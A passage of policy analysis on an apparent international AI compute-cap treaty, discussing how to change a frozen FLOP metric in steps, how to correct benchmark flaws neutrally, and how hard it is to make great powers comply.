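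The parties might also freeze the wrong metric. Researchers could be confident in methods that work at 10²⁵ FLOP but fail at 10²⁶, or new algorithms could make the FLOP figure meaningless. Raising the cap in steps limits the damage, since the parties can change the metric before the next step. They can also correct plain mistakes without waiting, as long as whoever makes the correction doesn't know whom it will help. For example, if a benchmark's answer key contained errors, outside experts could fix it before seeing any model's answers. A flaw that nobody notices in time would remain, and although a judge with unrestricted power to change the metric might catch it, that judge might equally invent a problem.

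Treaty wording cannot force a great power to comply. Finke assumes that the largest signatories would comply mainly to protect their reputations, and in the cases of the Appellate Body and the Iran sanctions, great powers refused to help operate a system after a result they disliked. The safeguards would bind Brazil or France more reliably than the United States or China.

These rules would still change what a great power has to do to stall. Under the MIRI draft, it can withhold its consent without breaking any rule. Under the redrafted clause, it would have to defy a published verdict after a known date. Unlike the Security Council over Iraq, the other parties wouldn't need to spend years arguing over whether it had broken its promise. Some of them could respond by making AI chips and chipmaking machines harder for it to buy, since a Dutch company makes the most advanced machines and factories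 in Taiwan produce most of the leading AI chips.
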